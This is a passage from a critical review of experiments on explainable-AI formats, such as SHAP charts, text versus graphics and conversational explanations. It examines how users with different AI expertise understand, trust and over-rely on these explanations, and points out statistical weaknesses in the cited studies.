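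SHAP's standard designs have some odd features that could have caused these results, so the researchers ran a follow-up with 279 new participants. They flipped the waterfall plot so that people could read it from top to bottom, and moved the force plot's positive contributions to the right, where the other charts have them. Neither change clearly helped. The force plot was no longer much worse than the bar chart, but the change from the first experiment was not statistically significant.

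The results don't show that the redesign achieved even that. The follow-up participants did worse on the importance questions with the bar chart, which had not changed. Together, the coefficients suggest that force plot scores on those questions stayed about the same while bar chart scores fell. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the old or new designs, so the two groups of recruits may simply have differed. Either way, the paper's conclusion that the force plot was "consistently worse" is too strong, because the force plot was worse in the first experiment but the second was inconclusive.

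### People who reported knowing more about AI

Collaris and colleagues had expected more expert users to benefit from the complex charts and novices to prefer the simple ones. That would be an interaction between expertise and chart type, and a strong enough one would reverse the charts' ranking. To test for it, they asked participants to rate their knowledge of machine learning, regression and explainable AI on five-point scales from no knowledge to "demonstrated expertise". They also asked about experience with charts and about what they call cognitive skills, although those items mostly measure whether a person enjoys thinking hard.

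There was no sign that AI knowledge changed which chart worked best, either in the first experiment or in the pooled data from all 546 people. The only pattern was for cognitive skills, and it was not what the researchers expected. High scorers did somewhat better on additivity with the bar chart, but lost this advantage with the waterfall plot.

In the pooled data, people who reported more AI knowledge found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower. The total effect was −0.023 in the proportion of correct answers for each unit of knowledge, or about a fifth of one question out of nine. This may be because some crowdworkers overrate what they know, or because others skimmed the charts, as the experts did in the Titanic study by Naqvi and colleagues. A lower score on these questions does not mean that knowledge makes people worse at examining models.

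### Why "all users" goes too far

Collaris and colleagues conclude from the missing interaction that their recommendations hold regardless of experience with AI. But a study can fail to detect a real interaction if too few of its participants differ enough in expertise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bar chart beats the waterfall plot by 4 points among people who know nothing about AI, and that this lead shrinks by 2 points with each step up the five-answer scale, so that the waterfall plot leads by 4 at the top. Suppose also that almost everyone in the sample gave the second or third answer, meaning that they have heard of machine learning or know its basic concepts. The bar chart leads by 2 points in the first of these groups and the charts tie in the second, and the researchers report that the charts are equally good for everybody. They miss the reversal because almost nobody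 in their sample gave the top two answers, where the waterfall plot is better.

Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. The uncertainty in an estimate of how a chart's advantage changes with expertise is roughly proportional to

1 / (s × √n)

where n is the number of participants and s is the spread (standard deviation) of their expertise. Halving the spread does as much harm as losing three-quarters of the participants. A sample of 546 with half the desired spread is therefore about as informative on this point as 137 people with all of it. Collaris and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect medium-sized differences between charts, not differences between groups in the effect of a chart.

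The article reports the participants' sex and nationality but not how many chose each answer about AI. Other samples from Prolific suggest that few would have chosen the top answer. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, 22 of 818 participants called themselves machine-learning experts. At that rate, about 15 of the 546 participants here would do so. Requiring a degree may have raised the number, but only a small fraction of machine-learning experts specialize in interpretability, so the sample may have included no interpretability specialists.

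Self-rating adds to the difficulty because someone who has finished an online course and someone who has spent five years developing explanation methods can both choose the top answer. If they respond differently to a chart, the scale hides the difference. A test of knowledge would separate them better.

The result may still transfer to specialists. Comparing bars that share a baseline takes eyesight more than knowledge of machine learning, so whatever makes a force plot awkward for a crowdworker may make it awkward for a specialist too. But if the main obstacle is an unfamiliar layout, people who use force plots every week have already overcome it. The order effects partly support this second explanation, since a few minutes with another chart helped people with additivity in the force plot, and specialists have had far more practice. The experiments can't show how much of the force plot's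 disadvantage would remain for specialists.

### From reading a chart to judging a model

One of the direction questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a given feature increased. The right answer was that you cannot tell, but 91% of participants predicted a rise or a fall. In the invented example, the $6,000 for rooms is how much this house's room count raises the prediction relative to the average. Another room might raise the predicted price further, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on the shape of the model. Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense, such as the belief that more crime makes houses cheaper, which would lead an auditor to describe the housing market instead of the model.

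Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, found the same weakness with a credit-scoring model. Of their 316 Prolific participants, 71% reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. The 54 people who saw only a SHAP chart with a brief note correctly answered 67.6% of the questions answerable from the chart, but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones as such. Another group first practised with a chat assistant that explained what the chart left out and then supplied a different chart with the missing information. Tested without the assistant, this group recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions. They also did better on the answerable ones, at 80.4%, so they had not simply learned to reply "cannot tell" to everything.

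That 37-point gain is far larger than any difference between charts in the housing study, although the questions were different. Knowing SHAP's limits mattered a great deal, and the choice of chart may matter less. Specialists presumably have much of this knowledge already, but a job title doesn't guarantee it, since many data scientists in the 2020 survey could not say what a SHAP score meant.

The best chart for a quiz may also not be the best for noticing that something is wrong. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* tested whether crowdworkers noticed problems in a loan model that favoured men. Each group of about 73 saw one kind of display, all adjusted to contain the same contributions. One was a bar chart in the style of LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to similar cases.

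| Display | Comprehension score | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-style bars | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |

The charts rank in the same order on comprehension as in the housing study's first experiment, apart from the near-tie at the top. The force plot ranks first on perceived bias and the waterfall plot last. People who saw the force plot also trusted the model least, which is appropriate because the model is discriminatory.

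The gaps are small. The researchers tested whether the six displays differed overall, but did not report a separate test for these two SHAP charts. Participants sometimes called a model discriminatory merely because sex was among its inputs, and no participant saw a force plot of a fair model. The force plot's mean may therefore reflect greater suspicion in general rather than a better ability to tell biased models from fair ones. The results give a reason to doubt that ranking formats by comprehension questions will predict how well they help people find faults, even among lay users, but they don't show that auditors should use force plots.

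An audit differs from the housing quiz in other ways too. Quiz participants answered set questions about one prediction at a time, and most of the answers were on the chart. An auditor has to choose which predictions to inspect, compare many of them, and decide whether a pattern is a fault or a reasonable use of the data. Collaris and colleagues planted no fault in their model, and they assumed the SHAP values described it accurately. They acknowledge that understanding the explanation is only a proxy for understanding the model.

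### Two small studies with trained participants

Collaris and colleagues cite Moreira Cunha and Barbosa (2024), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Visual Representations of SHAP Values*, to show that SHAP's standard charts can confuse trained people too. The participants had mathematical or statistical backgrounds, so the study could help check whether the ranking also holds for people with training. Cunha's (2025) master's dissertation, *Producing and Evaluating Visual Representations Toward Effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the details.

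Seven of the eleven valid respondents rated their knowledge of machine learning as advanced. The respondents classified patients from a diabetes dataset, which Cunha disguised as records of an unknown disease in extraterrestrials so that medical knowledge would not help. Each person saw one kind of chart: a bar chart, a waterfall plot or a beeswarm plot, which shows every case in the data as a dot. Nobody saw a force plot, so the study provides no evidence for or against the advice to avoid force plots.

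Respondents classified 40.6% of cases correctly with the bar chart, 37.5% with the beeswarm plot and 25% with the waterfall plot. The percentages imply that four people used the bar chart and four used the waterfall plot, with 13 and 8 correct answers out of 32 respectively. A gap of five answers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The waterfall group was the least accurate but the most confident, a combination that would be worrying in auditors if it held up in a larger sample.

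Some respondents did not know whether to give the true diagnosis or the model's prediction. In every round the model was wrong about half of the cases, where the two interpretations require opposite answers. Some cases were also much harder than others. Accuracy rose from 50% without an explanation to 59% with a chart, then fell to 9% when Cunha added a written description of the chart, but that last round included two cases that nobody got right. Cunha acknowledges the low statistical power and the uneven difficulty. Some trained people struggled with this task, but the study had no lay group and can neither confirm nor contradict the ranking that Collaris and colleagues found.

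*Explaining AI Without Code* does include both novices and experts. Its 20 participants used DashAI, a program for training models without writing code, to produce three explanations: a plot of how the predicted probability changes with a feature, a ranking of features by how much accuracy drops when their values are shuffled, and a SHAP chart of a single prediction. Success rates ranged from 80% for the SHAP chart to 100% for the feature ranking. But participants only had to display the explanation and interpret it aloud to succeed, and the stated criterion did not require the interpretation to be correct.

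Novices rated the explanations more favourably than experts did, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.082). Experts were more critical of how complete and detailed the explanations were. Novices also reported more trust, but the trust questionnaire's internal consistency was low (0.60, where researchers usually want at least 0.70). These differences fit the view that experts are harder to satisfy, but they do not affect a ranking of the formats.

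Satisfaction did not differ significantly between people who saw the explanations one after another and those who saw them together (p = 0.38), and the groups were too small to show whether experts and novices benefited from different arrangements. The three methods also describe different aspects of a model, so even a clear favourite would not show which chart best presents the same information.

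## Text against graphics for lay users, technical users and clinicians

Researchers have compared text with graphics in several groups of users, so we can check whether the ranking of the two formats holds across groups. The results seem to conflict. Lay users understood text better than graphics in one study, but in another it was the people familiar with AI who did. Clinicians liked text and relied on it too much.

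### What lay users like and what they understand

In *Visual, Textual or Hybrid*, Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021) gave people with different levels of expertise visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions and compared how well each group understood them. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but performed worse with them. The researchers then combined the two formats, and lay users understood the hybrid better than the graphics alone, which narrowed the gap between them and the experts.

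These findings suggest that the effect of format depends on expertise, but the same format may still be best for both groups. Experts may understand graphics better than lay users do and still do best with text. The narrower gap between the groups with the hybrid doesn't show that it helps experts. In a hypothetical example, experts score 80% with both graphics and the hybrid, while lay users score 50% with graphics and 70% with the hybrid. The gap falls from 30 points to 10 without any gain for experts. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, a follow-up by Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, applies the same comparison to health recommendations but focuses on lay users.

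People can also feel that they understand a text when they do not. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, explained the predictions of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. They used SHAP and a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which resets one feature at a time to a healthy baseline and reports how much the prediction changes:

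contribution of a feature = predicted risk − predicted risk with that feature at its baseline

For a fictitious patient called Joyce, the predicted risk is 31.90%. According to the text explanation, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". This means 30.793 percentage points, so without that symptom the prediction would be about 1.1%. But a reader could easily take it as a relative increase and conclude that the risk would otherwise be about 24%. The six listed contributions also add up to 108 percentage points, far more than the risk they explain, because several features have a large effect only in combination with the others.

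Rago and colleagues ran one study with the general public and another with medical students. Participants felt they understood the Occlusion-1 explanations better than the SHAP ones, and trusted them more. When the researchers separated the formats, participants rated the Occlusion-1 text significantly higher than the SHAP chart, but not the Occlusion-1 chart. The researchers concluded that a preference for text explained the result. This is plausible, but the text and the SHAP chart differ in content as well as format. A cleaner comparison is between the text and the chart of the same Occlusion-1 values, and the fact that only one of them rated significantly higher than the SHAP chart does not establish that the two differ.

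### Whether technical expertise changes the result

The same statistical problem affects the study that seems to contradict Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert most directly, *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024). The researchers interviewed 12 people about a graph that explained a book recommendation, then redesigned the graph and compared the new version with a one-sentence text and a SHAP chart. Each of 66 participants saw all three. The graph linked books with readers in common and used colour to show characteristics such as genre. The text said that the recommended book was similar to three others the person had read. The researchers classed 23 participants as experts, 32 as "insiders" and 11 as non-experts, based on participants' ratings of their own familiarity with AI.

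Text scored higher than the graph on a measure the researchers call objective understanding (p = 0.046). The difference was significant among experts alone (p = 0.022), but not among non-experts. Delarue and colleagues contrast this with the 2021 study, in which it was lay users who did better with text.

Eleven non-experts are too few to support that contrast. Suppose text had the same advantage among them as among the experts, with the same spread of scores. If we treat the experts' result as an ordinary paired t-test, a p-value of 0.022 with 23 people corresponds to a t of about 2.5. With 11 people, t would fall to 2.5 × √(11/23), or about 1.7, and the p-value would rise to about 0.12. The difference among non-experts would then not be significant, even though the format affected both groups equally. Sample size is a weaker explanation for the insiders' result, since they outnumbered the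 experts and the paper reports no significant difference for them either. The study's design allowed for a test of the interaction, which would have settled whether the groups differed, but Delarue and colleagues give no result for it on this measure.

The measure is a bigger problem, because it did not check whether participants were right. Participants rated their agreement with three statements about why the system had recommended the book. One was that the book was similar to those they had chosen, which they had just read in the text explanation. Another was that preferences shared with other readers counted only a little. The graph linked books with shared readers, so anyone who studied it had reason to disagree with that statement. If the researchers counted agreement as understanding, as their description suggests, reading the graph carefully would have lowered a person's score. In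 the earlier interviews, experts and insiders followed the links in the graph, while non-experts tended to look for familiar authors and genres. The experts' lower scores with the graph may therefore partly reflect closer reading.

Nevertheless, 29 of the 66 participants ranked the graph first and another 24 ranked it second, with no sign that preferences depended on expertise (p = 0.84). Some experts had said in the interviews that they saw no need to turn the graph into words, yet in the survey the experts rated text as more usable than the graph. Experts' stated preferences, like those of lay users, can evidently differ from their other responses to a format.

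*Visual or Textual* (Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether technical expertise and other personal characteristics change the effect of an explanation's format. The system in the study recommends videos and articles to students, based on concepts they have marked as not understood. The visual explanation showed how similar each item was to those concepts through coloured bands, bar charts and a word cloud. The textual version put the same scores into template sentences. All 54 participants used both. Expertise made no detectable difference to the effect of format on ratings of control, transparency, trust or satisfaction. Across all participants, graphics raised trust from 5.28 to 5.64 out of 7 and satisfaction from 4.01 to 4.21 out of 5, and 46 of the 54 preferred graphics.

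This is some evidence that preferences transfer between people with more and less technical knowledge. However, the test has the same weaknesses as the one in the housing study by Collaris and colleagues. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an effect of format, not an interaction. They recruited mostly through universities and measured expertise with two self-rated items about recommender systems.

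The study also has no comprehension test. Ul Ain and colleagues conclude that graphics produced more "appropriate trust", meaning trust in good recommendations and not in bad ones. But their scale measures willingness to depend on the system, and they did not compare trust in good and bad recommendations. The versions also differed in more than format. Participants had to press a button to see some of the scores in the textual version, while the coloured bands were visible immediately, and several gave not having to click as a reason for preferring graphics.

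### Clinicians and over-reliance on text

In medicine, experimenters can measure whether an explanation helps people make correct decisions. For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 medical students and doctors who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 X-rays. For every image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The researchers selected the images so that 70% of the suggestions were right.

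Participants saw 20 images with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a written explanation, and 20 with both. They believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. Three experienced radiologists had decided which suggestions were correct and rated the clinical correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. Unlike the data scientists in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, participants had a financial incentive to be careful, because the top fifth received double pay.

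Clinicians liked text best and saliency maps least. They estimated that the system with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though the two were equally accurate. Yet overall the format did not significantly affect the accuracy of their decisions.

That average does not show how differently people used the explanations. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with saliency maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with the two combined. When the AI's suggestion was wrong but its written explanation contained mostly correct clinical information, they agreed with the AI about 10 points more often than when they had no explanation. Text had an advantage when the AI was right but its explanation was poor, because people tended to agree anyway. Text therefore made people more willing to accept the AI's suggestions without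 making them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

The AI is wrong in 30% of cases, so a gain of 2.7 points on the other 70% offsets a loss of 6.2 points on those. The more often the model is right, the smaller the gain needed to offset the same loss. Auditors look for cases where a model fails, so ranking formats by average accuracy could lead them to choose one that makes those cases harder to spot.

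Combining the formats worked best when correct advice came with a correct explanation or wrong advice came with a poor one. In those cases, accuracy with both formats was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 6.3 points higher than with no explanation. When participants rightly rejected a suggestion, they tended to find saliency maps more useful the worse the maps were. A map that highlights an irrelevant part of the lung can reveal that something has gone wrong, while a fluent sentence may not. The benefit of the combination remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, though some of the study's other differences did not.

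All the participants had medical training, from students to radiology residents, so the study cannot compare domain experts with lay users. The researchers asked about familiarity with AI, and the statistical model allowed individuals to differ in skill, but it did not test whether skill or knowledge of AI changed the effect of the format. The radiologists rated whether the explanations were medically correct, not whether they described how the classifier had reached its suggestion. An auditor needs explanations that describe how the classifier reached its suggestion, and a model can produce a sound medical argument that had nothing to do with its prediction.

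*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports a similar problem with text in cybersecurity, particularly among novices. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students with a background in IT security classified alerts as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. An AI system recommended an answer and explained it in one of four ways. Confidence displays used bars and colours to show the AI's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. Text explanations gave the AI's reasoning in two or three sentences. Counterfactual explanations stated what would change the recommendation, and some had sliders for testing such changes. Hybrid explanations combined a confidence bar with written reasoning that users could open.

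| Explanation | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Text | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 |

Participants were significantly more accurate with the hybrid than with either of its parts, as in the best cases of the X-ray study. They read text fastest. Rajhans writes that novices over-trusted text, while professionals preferred explanations that they could manipulate or that were more structured. This would be an interaction between format and expertise, but Rajhans reports no separate accuracy or trust figures for the two groups and no test of the difference. Each group made only 48 decisions with each format. The "novices" also had security training, so they were not lay users.

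Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the last column of the table "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation. A higher score means more trust, and measuring calibration would require comparing that trust with how often the AI was right. The recommendations are also hard to reconcile with the findings, because Rajhans suggests text as the main format for junior analysts, who supposedly over-trusted it, with counterfactuals available as a second step.

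### Asking a question instead of searching a dashboard

Text explanations can be interactive. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that translates a typed question into a small programming language, runs the analysis and replies in words. The study compared it with an open-source dashboard in which users click through charts and tables. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. With each system, they answered five questions about a diabetes model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient.

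Slack and colleagues report how many questions people completed and how many of the completed ones they got right. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that each group answered correctly:

| Group | Dashboard | Conversation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | 49% | 79% | 30 points |
| People trained in machine learning | 46% | 94% | 48 points |

People with and without technical training both did much better with the conversation than with the other format. The trained group seemed to gain more, but Slack and colleagues do not report a test of this difference, and with 13 people in that group it is too uncertain to rely on.

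Their preferences showed the opposite pattern. Among healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use the conversation than the dashboard in future, compared with 54% of the trained group (seven of 13). This difference could easily be due to chance, but one machine-learning professional explained that they would almost always rather look at the data themselves than get an answer in seconds. The experts in the Titanic study had similar habits and often wrote their own code to check a point.

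The task strongly favoured the conversational system. Two questions about the most important features for a single prediction accounted for nearly half of all errors with the dashboard, because people had to find the right tab, select the right patient and sort the features. With TalkToModel, they could type the question almost word for word. The study did not test the search for an unknown fault, where an auditor has no such question to copy and a dashboard may show a pattern that nobody would have thought to ask about. TalkToModel also chooses automatically among several explanation methods, so the two systems may have differed in content as well as format.

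### Different outcomes and few tests of expertise

| Study | Preferred format | Result on understanding or accuracy | Evidence about expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert | Graphics (lay users) | Lay users better with text than with graphics | Groups differed in understanding |
| Delarue and colleagues | Graph | Text ahead, but on agreement ratings | Separate results for each group |
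| Ul Ain and colleagues | Graphics | Not measured | Interaction tested, none found |
| Kayser and colleagues | Text | No overall difference; text worse when the AI was wrong | Interaction not tested |
| Slack and colleagues | Conversation | Conversation ahead in both groups | Separate results for each group |
| Rajhans | No ranking | Hybrid and counterfactual most accurate | Claim without figures for each group |

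Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different outcomes. Ul Ain and colleagues found that people preferred graphics, as the 2021 study did among lay users, but their results don't show whether those people understood graphics better. Only the results of Delarue and colleagues seem to contradict the 2021 study on who benefits from text, and those results rest on a doubtful measure and a group of 11 non-experts.

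The graphics also varied too much for "text against graphics" to be a single comparison. A blurred heat map over an X-ray is very different from a bar chart. Clinicians ranked saliency maps last, while students liked coloured bands and word clouds. Nobody showed the same graphic to both groups, so the difference may come from the graphics or from what each group wants.

These studies therefore provide little evidence on whether expertise reverses the ranking of text and graphics. The one formal test concerned ratings, and none of the studies set out to recruit interpretability specialists. Combining text with graphics is the most promising option across the groups, since it helped lay users in the 2021 study, clinicians when the explanations were informative, and the mixed group of security analysts and students. But a combination usually gives people more information than either format alone,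 so part of its advantage may come from the content. To separate the effect of format from that of content, researchers would have to compare the combination with a text or chart that contains the same facts.

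## How people with and without an AI background read explanations

Experiments that record only preferences or accuracy reveal little about how people reached their answers. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) had people who were studying AI and people who knew nothing about it rank three kinds of explanation and justify each ranking in writing. Both groups took numbers as a sign of intelligence even when they could not tell what the numbers meant, but for different reasons.

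### Three robots and two groups

Participants imagined that they were explorers stranded in a protective dome on another planet. Their only food was in a depot beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava, and they had to rely on robots they could not control. They watched six videos in which three robots succeeded or failed at fetching the food. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them.

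The robot chose its moves using Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. These estimates are called Q-values, and the robot takes the action with the highest one. For example, if the Q-values were 0.4 for moving up, 1.7 for right, 0.9 for down and −0.6 for left, the robot would move right.

One robot gave reasons for its moves in everyday language. Another gave plain statements such as "I will move right". The third displayed only the Q-values (0.4, 1.7, 0.9 and −0.6 in the example), with no labels to show what the numbers were or which action each belonged to. Someone who had the labels could predict the robot's next move, but could not learn why the robot expected more from going right. Ehsan and colleagues therefore intended only the first robot's captions to justify its actions, and used the other two robots as baselines.

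The participants were 96 undergraduates from an AI course at a large public university in the US and 83 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Everyone took a five-question test on simple programs and basic AI concepts. Students needed at least four correct answers, while crowdworkers could have at most one and had to report knowing nothing about programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and level of education. The students had already taken exams on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that includes Q-learning.

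### How the groups ranked the explanations

Participants ranked the robots, with no ties allowed, on five dimensions: how understandable each robot's explanations were, how confident participants felt in its ability, how intelligent it seemed, how friendly it seemed, and how willing they were to give it a second chance after it failed. In the table, ">" marks a significant preference and "≈" marks a difference that was not significant.

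| Dimension | AI students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Reasons > statements > numbers | Reasons ≈ statements > numbers |
| Confidence | Reasons > statements ≈ numbers | Reasons ≈ statements > numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons > numbers > statements | No clear order |
| Friendliness | Reasons > statements > numbers | Reasons > statements > numbers |
| Second chance | Reasons > statements ≈ numbers | Reasons ≈ statements > numbers |

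The students preferred reasons on every dimension. The crowdworkers clearly preferred reasons to plain statements only on friendliness, although in a separate regression reasons also scored higher on understandability, intelligence and second chance. The groups disagreed mainly about the other two formats, numbers and plain statements. Students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain statements, but they judged the robot that displayed numbers to be more intelligent.

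Ehsan and colleagues tested the interaction between background and explanation format, as few of the studies of text and graphics did. Across all five dimensions, the odds that numbers would rank higher were 0.62 times the odds for plain statements among students, and 0.14 times among crowdworkers. The first ratio is 4.3 times the second, so background made a considerable difference to how people compared the two formats. The p-value is below 0.001, but it may be too small because each person supplied 15 ranks and the regression, as described, has only the robot and the group as predictors. Neither group put another format clearly ahead of reasons, so this was not a ranking reversal.

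The written reasons ranked highest overall but revealed the least about how the robots decided. A neural network modelled on translation systems generated them, and they were what a person might plausibly say while making the same moves. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that such text would not help someone who needs to understand the mechanism, for instance to debug it. Some of the text was also funny, and participants wrote that they liked this robot's personality and wanted it to succeed. Its charm may therefore have contributed as much to its high rankings as the fact that it gave reasons.

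### Two routes to faith in numbers

The students' written answers help explain why they thought the robot with numbers was intelligent. Many inferred from the mere presence of numbers that the robot must be using an algorithm, and they associated algorithms with logic and logic with intelligence. One student admitted not understanding the robot's method but could see that it was doing "mathematical calculations", whereas the plain statements showed no sign of a decision. Another thought that this robot should in theory succeed more often than the others.

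The inference fails because all three robots used the same algorithm and made the same moves, so the numbers could not be evidence that one was better. A few students worked out that each number belonged to an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and fewer still guessed that the numbers measured expected reward. These students understood the numbers reasonably well, but others expressed the same faith without understanding them.

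Some crowdworkers reached a similar conclusion because they could not understand the numbers. They reasoned that a machine using language too hard for them to follow must be thinking at a higher level. One could not understand the output and so "deemed it to be intelligent." Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity, and took precision as a sign of intelligence.

However, crowdworkers had less confidence in the robot that gave numbers than in the one that made plain statements, and were less willing to give it a second chance. Students also had more confidence in the robot that gave reasons. The experiment therefore shows that numbers can make a machine look intelligent, but not that people rely on numbers more than on other explanations.

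The ranking method also leaves some doubt about the students' faith in numbers. They may have ranked numbers above plain statements because they thought poorly of the statements, and one student wrote that the robot with statements "gave no explanation". Ties were not allowed, so anyone who realised that the robots were equally intelligent could not rank them that way. Ehsan and colleagues mostly use words such as "many" and "some" to describe how common each line of thought was, so the answers show that people reasoned in these ways but not how often.

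### Uses the designers had not intended

The students expected to use the numbers to debug the robot or predict its behaviour, and several said their AI course had prepared them to do so. One wanted to fix things "as an engineer" and considered numbers, unlike language, concrete and objective. Another thought pen and paper might be enough to find a pattern.

This makes some sense, because the Q-values did determine the robots' moves. With labels, a student could check whether a robot that rolled into the lava had expected a high reward from doing so. But the values don't show how the robot came to expect that reward, and without labels even that check requires guesswork. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that students saw far more diagnostic value in the numbers than was there.

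The crowdworkers unexpectedly used the plain statements to confirm that the robot was working properly. If it announced a move to the right and then moved right, they concluded that nothing strange was going on. Some also took its brevity as a sign that it knew what it was doing. However, the captions were stock phrases triggered by whatever action the robot took. A disastrous move would have matched its caption just as well as a good one, so the match was no evidence that the robot chose its actions well.

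Both groups read more into the displays than they could support, in ways that suited their own interests. The students imagined repairing the robot, while the crowdworkers wanted reassurance about a robot they imagined their lives depended on. An auditor's interests are closer to the students', so auditors might be drawn to any display that looks useful for diagnosing a fault, whether or not it is.

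### Why the same remedy may not work for both

Suppose a student and a crowdworker both rank the robot with numbers first for intelligence. An experiment that collects only rankings would record the same result for both. If the designers then labeled each number with its action, the crowdworker might be less impressed because the numbers would no longer be mysterious. The labels might impress the student more by confirming the student's belief that the numbers meant something. The same change could reduce over-trust in one group and increase it in the other, and researchers could not predict this from the original rankings.

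Ehsan and colleagues therefore propose different remedies for the two groups. For students, they suggest combining numbers with words and adding prompts to reflect, so that students notice how little the numbers explain. Training could also include cases in which the numbers are wrong. For people without an AI background, they suggest examples showing that numbers they can't decipher can be meaningless. Such examples would probably do little for students who already expect to decipher the numbers.

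The researchers did not test these remedies. They suggest that their findings may help explain why data scientists over-trust SHAP, which also outputs numbers, but their experiment included neither SHAP nor data scientists.

### AI students and interpretability specialists

Participants reported only impressions, and none had to find a fault. If Ehsan and colleagues had planted an error in the Q-values and asked participants to locate it, they could have tested the students' belief that the numbers would help with debugging. Students and crowdworkers may also have differed in other ways, such as their familiarity with technology. The researchers acknowledged this and did not claim to have isolated the effect of AI knowledge.

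Students in an AI course also know far less than interpretability specialists. They had learned enough to expect numbers to be useful, but most could not recognise Q-values without labels. A specialist might recognise them, or refuse to judge the robot until someone explained what the numbers were.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues in which people rated explanations of psychological findings. Adding irrelevant facts about the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not to 48 neuroscience experts. If numbers have the same effect, results from AI students would exaggerate how much numbers impress specialists.

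In an online experiment with 430 people, Väth and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. But their expertise scale ran from no high-school diploma to neuroscience professor, so it combined general education with specialist knowledge. Their classroom data also show that irrelevant neuroscience does not always raise students' ratings. Over several years, 887 undergraduates each rated one explanation from −2 to 2, and the good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it.

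In the closest precedent for faith in numbers, *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge two research abstracts, one of which had an equation from an unrelated paper added. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated the abstract with the equation 6.6 points higher than the other. Those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Technical training appeared to protect people from being impressed by mathematics. This seems at first to contradict the robot study, in which the AI students were more favourable to numbers than the crowdworkers were.

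The two results may be compatible. Eriksson's equation had nothing to do with the research in the abstract, and a mathematician could see that from the text alone. The robot's numbers were a real part of its decision, but nothing on the screen showed how little of the decision they could explain. If this accounts for the difference, technical knowledge helps people reject plainly irrelevant numbers but is less effective at keeping them from overestimating what a genuine readout explains. Auditors are more likely to face genuine readouts that they could overestimate.

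These parallels need some caution, because related effects have not always replicated. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that did not reproduce the earlier finding that irrelevant jargon from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology, makes explanations more satisfying.

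### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Some recent experiments compare people with more and less AI experience, though none has repeated the robot task. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) measured what people did instead of asking for impressions. Their 283 participants from Prolific predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final choice. The system was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, and others saw highlighting, text or a bar chart showing which facts about the student had mattered most.

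When the AI was wrong and their own first choice was right, people with AI experience switched to the wrong answer 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without it. This goes against the idea that an AI background generally increases over-trust. But people without AI experience switched most often after seeing text (73.3%), while people with AI experience switched most often after seeing the bar chart (59.0%) and only 36.9% of the time after seeing text.

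With text, people without experience also followed the AI's advice 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, so the text persuaded them almost regardless of whether the AI was right. With the bar chart, experienced people followed correct advice 53.0% of the time, slightly less often than they followed wrong advice. This fits the suggestion from the robot study that technically minded people are less critical of quantitative displays.

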